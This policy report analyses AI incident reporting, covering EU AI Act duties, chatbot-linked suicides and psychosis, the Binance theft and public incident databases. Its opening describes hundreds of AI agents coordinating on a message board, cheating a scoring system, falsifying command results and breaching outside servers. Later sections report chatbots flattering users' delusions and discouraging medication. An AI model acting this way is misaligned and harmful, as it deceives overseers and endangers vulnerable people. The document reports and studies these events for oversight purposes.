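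The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack (summarized in Greenblatt, 2026). Within hours, the agents found a general way to cheat, then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. They most often joined the attack to learn how the scoring system worked. More than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified results of computer commands, but the ones the investigators saw were trials of the technique and easy to notice. Agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

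The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company limited what they could examine. Almost all their data came from July 7 to 13, and they did not assess the safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Their report therefore supports OpenAI's explanation of why the agents acted as they did, but can't confirm the company's account of what the agents took. OpenAI based that account on its own investigation and on advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike.

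The case also shows why a reporting system shouldn't assume that one AI system causes each incident. In January, *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) had criticized the EU's draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk AI systems for making this assumption. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, so an investigator who read one agent's transcript would have missed most of what happened.

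Anthropic announced its three breaches on July 30. Its Claude models had been taking cybersecurity tests in environments that were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but a configuration error had left them connected. According to Hardwareluxx, the models got in through weak passwords or systems that required no login, and did not use newly discovered flaws.

Officials said both companies told the European Commission about their incidents before they told the public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20 and announced it the next day, so its first notice to the Commission was well within the Code's five-day limit. The sightings in late May didn't start the five-day period, because the breach of Hugging Face hadn't happened yet. But a full investigation of those sightings might have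 prevented the breach.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), OpenAI had to report the breach under the AI Act, but developers may not have to report similar incidents in future. This is plausible because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results, not by how dangerous the model's behaviour was.

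Nobody died or was injured in the attack, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. But the agents did obtain private data. If it included personal information about people in the EU, there may have been a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Hugging Face's costs might also count as serious harm to property, though this is less certain. If another group of agents broke into a similar server that held only test answers, and its owner quickly repaired the damage, the agents' behaviour would be just as worrying, but the developer might have nothing to report.

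Fischer and Presta suggest that even the attack on Hugging Face arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident, because it led to none of the four kinds of harm. They add that Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding.

The Code's text supports both sides on whether developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach that causes none of the Act's four harms. It has a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which would have little purpose if developers had to report only those that also caused one of the harms. But its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. A developer that has signed the Code should report a breach even if it causes none of the harms, since the drafters evidently intended this, but the AI Office might find it difficult to fine a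 developer that didn't.

Experts and officials also disagree about whether the Act applies to tests at all. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that some experts therefore think the Act doesn't cover these incidents. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, also say that the current rules leave out the testing phase. But the Commission's spokesman said in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market.

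The Code supports the Commission's view, because signatories commit to reporting incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act. The Commission's argument is also easier to make for the Hugging Face incident than it might be for a future one, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part. OpenAI described only the other main model as "pre-release", and later said it had never intended to release it. If an internal prototype had acted alone, a developer could argue more convincingly that the incident involved no model on the market.

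The trigger in US state laws that comes closest to applying is probably a model's deception of its developer. The agents' falsified command results are some evidence of this, but the investigators found little sign that the agents intended to deceive people. Fischer and Presta conclude that no such breakout has clearly met the state laws' definition.

OpenAI appears to interpret its EU duty narrowly. The Commission confirmed in September that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems, according to Euractiv. OpenAI also didn't report that its agents had used a German-language website as a message board. Neither event clearly led to one of the Act's four harms, so these decisions may have been lawful. But the RubyGems activity happened about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and a report at the time could have warned regulators that OpenAI's agents were reaching other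 organisations' systems.

The Code gives regulators another way to learn about such events. A developer must update its report on a model if a near miss seriously weakens the argument that the model's risks are acceptable, and the AI Office must receive the new version within five business days of its approval. However, the developer only has to finish the update within a "reasonable" time, so this is a poor substitute for an early warning. It would be better to amend the Act so that developers must report any serious breach by a model they have lost control of, whatever harm follows.

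### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

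If the answers to these requests are insufficient, the Office can test a model itself, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Companies that ignore a request or give misleading answers risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission did not name the developers that received the safety requests in August, but Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, identifies them as OpenAI and Anthropic. It says the Office had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Hardwareluxx noted that the Commission had so far only requested information and had not found a breach of the Act, although Fischer and Presta describe the requests as an investigation.

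The AI Office will need considerable technical skill to check the answers. The outside investigators needed three people and 1,300 transcripts to study one week of one incident. The Office has about 125 staff for all its work, which Benifei considers far too few.

The AI Office also needs a way to use what it learns. In February 2026, Christoph pointed out in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that no system yet existed for using combined incident data to correct the tests that developers run before release. Aviation and drug regulators already use incident data this way. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the AI Office could ask every developer whether its monitoring covers internal tests as well as released products.

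The Commission does not appear to have published a count of the serious incident reports it has received. Its spokesman said in October that the rules had already made companies provide information, but declined to give details. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. This suggests that the companies' earlier reports and briefings had not given it a complete count.

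## Judging whether AI caused a harm

A developer who follows the Code must report a death on a reasonable suspicion that its model contributed. Evaluators who want to learn from the death have to go further and work out what part the model played. It helps to separate three questions:

- Did the people involved use AI?
- Did the AI contribute to the harm?
- Would the harm have happened without it?

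Suppose a criminal has a chatbot write a fraudulent email, and a recipient believes it and loses $5,000. The criminal used AI, and the AI contributed to the loss because the victim believed what it wrote. But if the criminal could have written an equally convincing email in ten minutes, the victim would probably have lost the money anyway. Estimates of marginal risk also compare what happens with and without the model, but they average over many possible events instead of examining one that has happened.

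### What regulators, courts and scientists require

Under the Code, a model's involvement counts if it "directly or indirectly" led to the harm. The glossary doesn't define "indirectly", and developers don't have to show that the person would have lived without the model. A death could therefore be reportable even if a chatbot was one of several influences on the person.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) has a stricter test for high-risk AI systems, such as some recruitment tools. An incident counts as a cause if "without it, the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred", or probably would not have. The cause can be indirect, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis. Because the test is about the harm "in its concrete form", a severely depressed person's suicide on a particular night counts if it would not have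 happened that night without the incident, even if the person might have died at some later time.

The draft doesn't cover general-purpose models. A developer who used its test would report fewer deaths than the Code requires. The Code's lower standard makes sense for a report because nobody can work out in ten days what would have happened without the model.

Courts need stronger grounds before they order a company to pay. In California, where families have filed many of the chatbot lawsuits, plaintiffs generally have to show that a product was more likely than not a "substantial factor" in the harm. The product's contribution must be more than trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. A product usually isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

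Scientists usually compare groups of people. As an invented example, suppose that 60 in 10,000 depressed people who use a chatbot attempt suicide in a year, compared with 40 in 10,000 who don't use one, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. If the chatbot never prevents an attempt, the share of attempts it causes is:

(rate with chatbot − rate without chatbot) / rate with chatbot = (60 − 40) / 60 = 1/3

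These figures don't identify the 20 people who would not otherwise have attempted suicide. A court with no other evidence would put the chance that the chatbot caused any one attempt at one in three, and would reject all 60 claims, including the 20 valid ones. The rate would have to more than double before each claim was more likely than not to be valid. The 20 is also a net figure, so the chatbot could have led to 30 attempts and prevented ten. To judge a single case, an investigator needs evidence about that person.

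### The lawsuits over suicides

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They say ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling them. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, says in its *Litigation Case Study* that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, and kept the conversation going even as warnings about self-harm on his account increased tenfold.

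OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a "full reading" of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that, by OpenAI's account, Adam told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, that people he turned to had ignored him, and that a higher dose of his medication had made him suicidal. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of service by discussing suicide. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

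Much of this evidence fits both accounts. Earlier suicidal thoughts are another possible cause, but they would also make a teenager more vulnerable to a chatbot that encouraged them. The reports of 100 suggestions to seek help and of frequent mentions of suicide could both be accurate, since each side chose different messages from the same record. The argument about the terms of service is much weaker, because a company can easily foresee that some distressed teenagers will talk to its chatbot about suicide, and breaking a rule doesn't change the effect of the replies.

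Outsiders can't use the full conversations to judge whether AI caused the harm, because the logs in OpenAI's filing are under seal. An online encyclopedia entry on *Raine v. OpenAI* listed the lawsuit as ongoing in March 2026, and no verdict or settlement appears to have followed.

The agreement to settle *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is not evidence that a chatbot caused a teenager's death or that it did not. Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, whose technology Google had licensed, in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. He was 14 and had spent a lot of time talking to one of Character.AI's chatbots. In January 2026 a federal judge in Florida dismissed the case because the parties had agreed to settle. The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026) describes five such agreements,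 including this one. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case.

A newer lawsuit involves fewer known alternative causes. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his family's account that he had no history of mental illness and had used ChatGPT for nearly three years for things like homework and hiking routes. In January he began asking it about Stoic philosophy. The family says the chatbot led him towards nihilism over the next three months, and that police identified these conversations as a contributing factor. If the account is accurate, the evidence that ChatGPT contributed to his death is stronger than it would be for someone with a long history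 of mental illness. But depression can go unnoticed, and a growing interest in nihilism could be a symptom of it as well as a cause.

In other cases the illness clearly came first. A Californian with bipolar disorder claims that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. His earlier diagnosis doesn't defeat that claim, because he says the chatbot made an existing illness worse.

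### What chat logs can and cannot show

A chat log is unusually good evidence of what a product did. An investigator can see who first raised an idea, whether the chatbot challenged it, how the replies changed over time, and whether the user was awake in the middle of the night. Drug investigators have no comparable record, because a pill doesn't leave a record of its effects.

A chat log starts only when the person opens the chatbot, so it may not show that an illness began earlier. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media contained coded messages about a mission. Doctors had already diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication before he began spending most of his evenings with a chatbot. Someone who read only those conversations might have concluded that the chatbot had made him ill.

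Even a long log can leave out the most important evidence about what caused a harm. The parents of a 13-year-old girl found thousands of messages from the three months before she went to hospital, including replies that suggested she had supernatural powers. But *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports that she also had a fever, confusion and a week of total insomnia, so doctors had to look for a physical illness as well.

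*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. The doctors had only part of his chat record. In it, ChatGPT praised his "billion-pound brain" and played down the possibility that he was manic, although it also advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. He didn't ask for this flattery in the chats they had, but he could have done so in another. He later gave the same prompt to a different model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. This is some evidence that a safer reply was possible, but not that he would have followed it.

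### How drug-safety specialists grade a single case

Drug regulators often face the same difficulty, because many patients who become ill after taking a medicine were already unwell or were taking something else. Many regulators use the WHO-UMC scale, developed by the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. Its main grades are "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely". An assessor can also choose "conditional" when more information is expected, or "unassessable" when the information is inadequate and nobody can add to it. An assessor without access to the sealed logs would grade the Raine case "conditional".

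*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented case to test this on. "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis, had gone 36 hours without sleep when she began using GPT-4o. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. It warned her that it could not replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. After another sleepless night using the chatbot, she was admitted to a psychiatric hospital, convinced she could communicate with her brother. The table compares her first episode with the WHO-UMC criteria.

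| Criterion | Certain | Probable | Possible | Ms. A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Plausible | Reasonable | Reasonable | Entered hospital within hours of intensive use |
| Other causes | Cannot explain the event | Unlikely to explain it | Could also explain it | Lack of sleep, a prescribed stimulant, a mood disorder |
| After stopping | Recovery supports the link | Recovery is clinically reasonable | Unknown or unclear | Left hospital after seven days without delusions, but had also taken antipsychotic drugs and stopped the stimulant |
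| After restarting | The event normally returns | Not required | Not required | Relapsed three months later, but again with little sleep, back on the stimulant and off the antipsychotic |
| Type of event | A specific, recognised reaction | Any | Any | Psychosis, which has many causes |

The appropriate grade is "possible". The timing fits, and Pierre told Live Science that the woman's belief arose only during the night of heavy chatbot use. But the other causes rule out "probable". Her relapse is not a clean second test of the chatbot's effect, because much else had changed. She was also using GPT-5 by then, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement.

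No case of this kind could be rated "certain", because psychosis is not specific to chatbot use in the way that a sudden severe allergic reaction can be specific to penicillin. After a death, investigators also can't observe what happens when use stops, so one of the normal criteria for "probable" can't be met.

Pierre and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the logs that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming the delusions. This is consistent with a WHO-UMC grade of "possible". The messages are strong evidence that ChatGPT helped shape Ms. A's beliefs. However, because people who become psychotic often build their delusions around the technology of the day, the messages are only weak evidence that she would have stayed well without it. WHO-UMC has no separate criterion for what a product said to its user, and evaluators who adapt the scale for chatbots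 should add one.

They should also grade each harm separately. Shah and Morrin consider drugs the more likely cause of their patient's mania and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative, so the grade for the mania would be "unlikely". But the patient refused his first antipsychotic medication partly because of advice from a chatbot, and the transcript shows ChatGPT discouraging him from taking it, so the evidence that it contributed to the refusal is much stronger. It is unclear how much the refusal harmed him, because he accepted the drug on admission and later recovered after stopping it.

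The scale makes assessors more consistent, but its guidance says that it cannot prove a connection or measure how much a drug contributed. The grade "possible" covers everything from a weak suspicion to an even chance. A grade is most useful when the assessor publishes the evidence for each criterion, so that others can dispute a particular step.

### The Binance theft

People investigating attacks on companies rarely have a patient history or a single chat log to examine, and the victims and AI companies control much of the evidence. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported on October 30 that there was no evidence the thieves had used AI. Four days later, Binance published an initial report that listed one of its own AI tools among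 the thieves' methods.

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises Binance's account of a campaign that lasted months. In June, an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded software that had been tampered with. In September, a fake recruiter tricked another employee into opening a malicious file. On October 20, the thieves used that employee's computer and Binance's internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' computers. Nine days later, they used a permission on one of those two computers in the theft. The FBI blamed North Korea, which rejected the accusation.

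Of the two AI tools in this incident, only the internal one may have contributed to the harm. The coding tool that the engineer wanted in June was bait, and any popular program could have worked as well.

It is harder to say whether the theft would have happened without the internal tool. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, pointed out that the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad permissions required no language model. This is a good reason not to call the whole campaign an AI attack, but it doesn't show that the thieves could have reached those two computers some other way. An investigator would need to know what the tool did on October 20 and what other routes were open. If the tool only carried out commands that the employee's account already allowed, the main fault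 may lie in those access rights.

Statements from the people involved call for some caution. In Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier*, Changpeng Zhao warned that AI puts every financial platform at risk. He may be right, but he is a Binance shareholder, and blaming AI draws attention away from the company's own security.

### A largely automated espionage campaign

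The evidence that attackers used AI is stronger in a case Anthropic described in November 2025, because the company could observe the attackers' use of Claude directly. Investigators of most cyberattacks have to infer which tools the attackers used. Anthropic said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. It estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few key decisions in each operation.

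Some outside security researchers questioned how new or automated the campaign was. They objected that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that defenders normally share to help others look for the same attackers. They also noted that the group relied mostly on common hacking tools, and some suspected the report was partly marketing.

Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some outsiders had a chance to check parts of its report. It also corrected an exaggerated figure for the attack's speed, and the original report acknowledged that Claude had sometimes overstated its findings or invented data. Technical traces would have helped others confirm the break-ins, but not how much of the work Claude did. An outsider would need access to the account records to check the estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of it.

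Even if that estimate is right, AI didn't necessarily cause 80% to 90% of the harm. A state-sponsored group may have enough skilled staff to break into the same organisations without AI, but more slowly. Or it may have attempted so many targets only because AI reduced the labour involved, in which case some victims would have escaped without it. Bengio and colleagues wrote more cautiously in February 2026 that AI companies' analyses indicate that state-associated groups use AI tools "to assist" their operations.

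### Counting too many harms and counting too few

An evaluator who counts every harm in which AI was present can overstate the harm AI caused. The OECD's online monitor of AI incidents and hazards draws on news reports. One entry, OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that links more than $600 million in thefts to AI. Even if the thieves used AI in every theft, they might have stolen some of that money without it. The monitor also has an entry on AI systems that prevented losses by helping Binance block fraud.

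AI can be a cause of a harm even when other factors contributed, so the opposite mistake is to count only harms that AI caused alone. This would exclude almost every suicide and cyberattack, because illness, other people or poor security nearly always play a part.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, provide figures that show how much the choice matters. They searched the records of an American medical centre for patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes described some involvement of AI:

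| Which patients the evaluator counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Everyone whose notes described an involvement of AI | 73 |
| Those whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis | 28 |
| Those in whom a chatbot had brought on new symptoms after previous good health | 3 |

The 73 include 17 people who used chatbots for ordinary tasks, such as looking for recipes, and 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Counting all of them would greatly exaggerate the harm. Counting only three would leave out 18 people whose existing symptoms a chatbot had made worse. The middle figure is the most useful, but it is uncertain because the researchers relied on clinicians' notes instead of chat logs and say that their design "cannot establish causation".

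Investigators can attribute part of a financial loss to AI, rather than all or none of it. For example, if they believed that the Binance thieves would have had a 60% chance of success without the AI tool, they could attribute 40% of the loss to it, or about $2.5 billion. The 60% is invented, and nobody has published such an estimate. Until investigators have evidence for one, they should record the full loss, describe AI's role in it, and leave the share due to AI blank.

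## Measuring how often incidents happen

Once investigators have judged which harms AI contributed to, evaluators need two numbers to estimate how often such harms happen: a count of incidents and a measure of exposure. Exposure is how much the AI was used while those incidents occurred, measured in users, conversations or miles driven, for example. Several public collections provide incident counts, but for most AI products only the developer knows the exposure.

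### What the public collections count

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names three databases meant to capture public information about AI harms in general: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies).

The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. Anyone can submit a report, such as a news article or court filing, and human editors decide whether it belongs to an existing incident or needs a new entry. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) put the total at just over 750 incidents in 2024. Sean McGregor, who runs the organisation behind the database, put the total at 6,173 reports in a talk in May 2026 (McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). By mid-November,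 the newest entry on the database's home page was Incident 1828.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The database's editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, but they don't investigate whether each allegation is true. An event counts as a near harm if a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own fault and shuts down. Editors record a later lawsuit over an incident as another report on it, not as a new incident.

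Each incident adds one to the count, however many victims it has. Incident 1824 covers a Taiwanese fraud ring that allegedly cheated more than 20,000 people, while Incidents 1477 and 1478 cover two scams on Florida households that had each lost a dog. Editors may also record a whole campaign as one incident and some of the events within it as others, so the same harm can appear twice.

The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of editors. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the daily procedure:

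1. A news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles and groups those about the same event.
2. OpenAI's models sort the events that involve AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.
3. Another model writes a summary and adds details such as the country and type of harm.
4. The same model compares the event with similar entries and merges those that match.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,712 entries at the start of November 2026, roughly 1,080 more than in mid-September. In those seven weeks it added more than half as many entries as the AI Incident Database has collected in eight years, partly because it includes hazards as remote as Poland's purchase of military drones. In September it also had two entries for the same pledge by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down AI development.

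The monitor's labels are also unreliable. It classed an AI-guided injection into a mouse's brain as an incident although, according to the summary, nobody reported any harm. One entry on the Binance theft describes it as an AI-driven hack, while another from the same day, about a comment by Elon Musk, says the theft involved no AI. The OECD also adds articles to an event for only four days and warns that later ones are likely to become a separate event, so a lawsuit that stays in the news for two years could produce several entries.

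AIAAIC covers controversies as well as incidents, so an entry need not involve any harm. It also covers algorithms other than AI. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) drew 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC for a tool that matches past incidents to new products. AIAAIC's own total may be larger.

| Collection | Where entries come from | What one entry is | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Reports that anyone can submit, and editors' own searches | An alleged harm or near harm, with all the reports about it | Numbered up to 1828 in November 2026 |
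| OECD monitor | News articles | A group of articles about one incident or hazard, mostly from the same few days | About 18,712 in November 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Public information | An incident or controversy involving AI, an algorithm or automation | At least 2,034 incidents |

Adding the three totals would count many events two or three times. Researchers also can't easily merge the entries, because the databases record different details and have no common set of categories, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

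### Why a rising count does not show a rising risk

Reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the total for 2025 had passed that of 2024 by October, Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* from the AI Incident Database's figures. It is tempting to conclude that AI is becoming more dangerous. But Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that a count mixes three things: how often harm happens for a given amount of use, how much use there is, and how likely people are to notice and report a harm. In simplified form:

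recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share reported

Suppose that a database records 40 incidents with a chatbot in one year and 80 in the next. The table gives three invented explanations for the second year:

| | Users | Harms per million users | Total harms | Share reported | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 40 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Second year, if use grew | 40 million | 20 | 800 | 10% | 80 |
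| Second year, if use and reporting grew | 20 million | 20 | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| Second year, if the chatbot became more dangerous | 10 million | 80 | 800 | 10% | 80 |

In both of the first two explanations, the count doubles while the rate per user halves. However, the number of people harmed doubles in one and stays the same in the other. A parent deciding whether to let a child use the chatbot needs the rate per user, and a health service planning for patients needs the total number of people harmed, but the count of 80 gives neither.

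The share of harms that reaches a database depends heavily on who is looking for them. The AI Incident Database added 109 incidents from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July, an increase of 36%. But Daniel Atherton, its lead editor, warns against treating clusters of incidents in the second batch as a measure of how often harm occurred (Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*). At least 15 of the 148 incidents came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had searched the local press there for earlier cases after seeing reports of fake election videos. For the previous roundup, Atherton had searched news sources across the Balkans for missed incidents.

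Tang and colleagues' figures could be misread in a similar way. Their first collection had 346 incidents from 18 months, and they later added 1,688 from the next 20 months, more than four times as many per month. But they had set up automatic monthly updates, so some of the increase may come from how they gathered the data.

Counts for past years keep changing, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). For example, a scam dated 2020 entered the AI Incident Database in mid-2026. An apparent fall in incidents in the latest months may therefore mean only that the reports haven't arrived yet.

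The OECD divides its incident counts by all AI news and reports that incidents have fallen as a share of it. This corrects for growing press interest in AI, but it doesn't account for how much people use AI. News coverage of many product launches in one month would lower the share even if the products were no safer.

### Three corrections and six phases

Epidemiologists have long worked with late and incomplete counts of disease. Abraham and colleagues used their methods to make three corrections to data from the AI Incident Database.

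Researchers corrected for reporting delays by measuring how long incidents usually take to be reported, then increasing the counts for recent months, a method statisticians call nowcasting. For example, if only a quarter of incidents normally come to light within a month, five reports for last month would suggest about 20 incidents. They adjusted for exposure, meaning how much a system was used, with miles driven or, where nobody had measured use, a substitute. They also used Google searches on the subject to estimate how many extra reports came from media attention. This last correction can remove too much, because people may also search for a subject more often when the harm really is increasing.

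Abraham and colleagues then assigned each month to one of six phases:

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have gone unnoticed |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and rates very low, with no sustained growth |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level, and attempts to lower it have made little difference |
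| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have visibly reduced their rate and severity |
| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild for the amount of use, because controls work |

A type of harm can also return to an earlier phase, for example if a safeguard stops working. The phases are meant to guide action when exact rates are unavailable. A government might only monitor a harm in the first two phases, but send investigators once it is expanding rapidly.

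People already want declarations of this kind and may give them too much weight. A post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* reported the post's claims as the findings of a "study".

### Self-driving cars, where the count can be checked

Abraham and colleagues tested their method on self-driving cars because California has unusually good data. Companies that test such cars there must report every collision to the state within ten days and their cars' mileage every year. The researchers could therefore compare incidents found in media coverage with the mandatory reports.

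The media-based data covered 75 incidents and 565 reports from July 2014 to February 2025. Reports arrived 170 days after the incident on average, and 57% of months had no incidents. California's records contained 793 collisions, with up to 22 in one month, whereas the media-based data never had more than four incidents in a month.

The two sets of data were barely correlated, with a coefficient of 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Allowing for a two-month delay raised it only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant. When the researchers assigned phases to both sets, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

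The media-based data sometimes showed incidents rising when they had fallen. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In the state's records, its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the media-based data, incidents were somewhat more frequent in the six months after the suspension than before it, because press coverage had surged. Abraham and colleagues had not corrected for media attention in this case because they assumed that bursts of coverage are brief and don't bias the data.

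Press bias explains only part of the mismatch. The 75 incidents came from several states and included events other than collisions, such as a navigation app directing drivers towards a wildfire, so even a perfect record of them would not have matched a list of Californian collisions.

From December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data, the cars drove 23.4 million miles in California and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat, while the rate per mile fell slightly. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the incidents result from wider use rather than growing danger. That is plausible, but neither trend was statistically significant, and the rate counts incidents from several states but miles only from California.

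The automatically assigned phases were also unreliable. Raising one threshold slightly moved 26 months, a fifth of the whole period, from "endemic and unmitigated" to "endemic and mitigated". The rules classified February 2025 as "rapid expansion", which the researchers attribute to the growing number of cars. Their definition of that phase requires incidents to grow faster than use, but the rules couldn't test for this because they used incident counts without mileage for most of the period.

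Abraham and colleagues then read the incident reports as an expert would. They set aside incidents with Tesla cars, whose drivers were supposed to be supervising, and looked for changes in where and how widely companies were operating. They found Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, and Cruise's expansion in 2022 and withdrawal in 2023. They say they identified two of the turning points in the state's data that matter most for policy.

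This is encouraging, but it isn't a fair test of expert judgement, because the team had already analysed the state's data and no separate panel took part. The team also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so any increase in incidents had to come from more driving. A panel that made the same assumption couldn't detect a rise in the risk per mile.

### Deepfakes, where nobody knows the exposure

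The second case was about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Its 296 incidents, from March 2017 to September 2025, include both fraud and other deepfakes, such as one of Taylor Swift, although Abraham and colleagues introduce it as a study of fraud. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers needed an indirect measure of exposure.

They chose GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark software on the code-sharing site. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake programs and halved each star's value every two years, because old tools fall out of use.

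Stars are a weak measure of use, because someone can star a program and never run it, or run it thousands of times without starring it. The count also excludes scammers who use a commercial voice-cloning service. If criminals moved from the eight programs to such a service, the number of deepfakes could rise sharply while the measure of exposure stayed the same. The incident rate would then seem to rise even if each deepfake was no more likely to do harm.

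With this measure, the researchers found a jump in risk in March 2022, followed by 43 months at a higher level. The jump remained when they varied the two-year period and other settings. But every version used stars from the same eight programs, so the matching results can't show that stars track real use.

The results for 2025 show how much the adjusted risk depends on the substitute. From February to September, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than ever before, yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-term average because the number of stars had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk really returned to normal or the number of stars just grew faster than the number of incidents.

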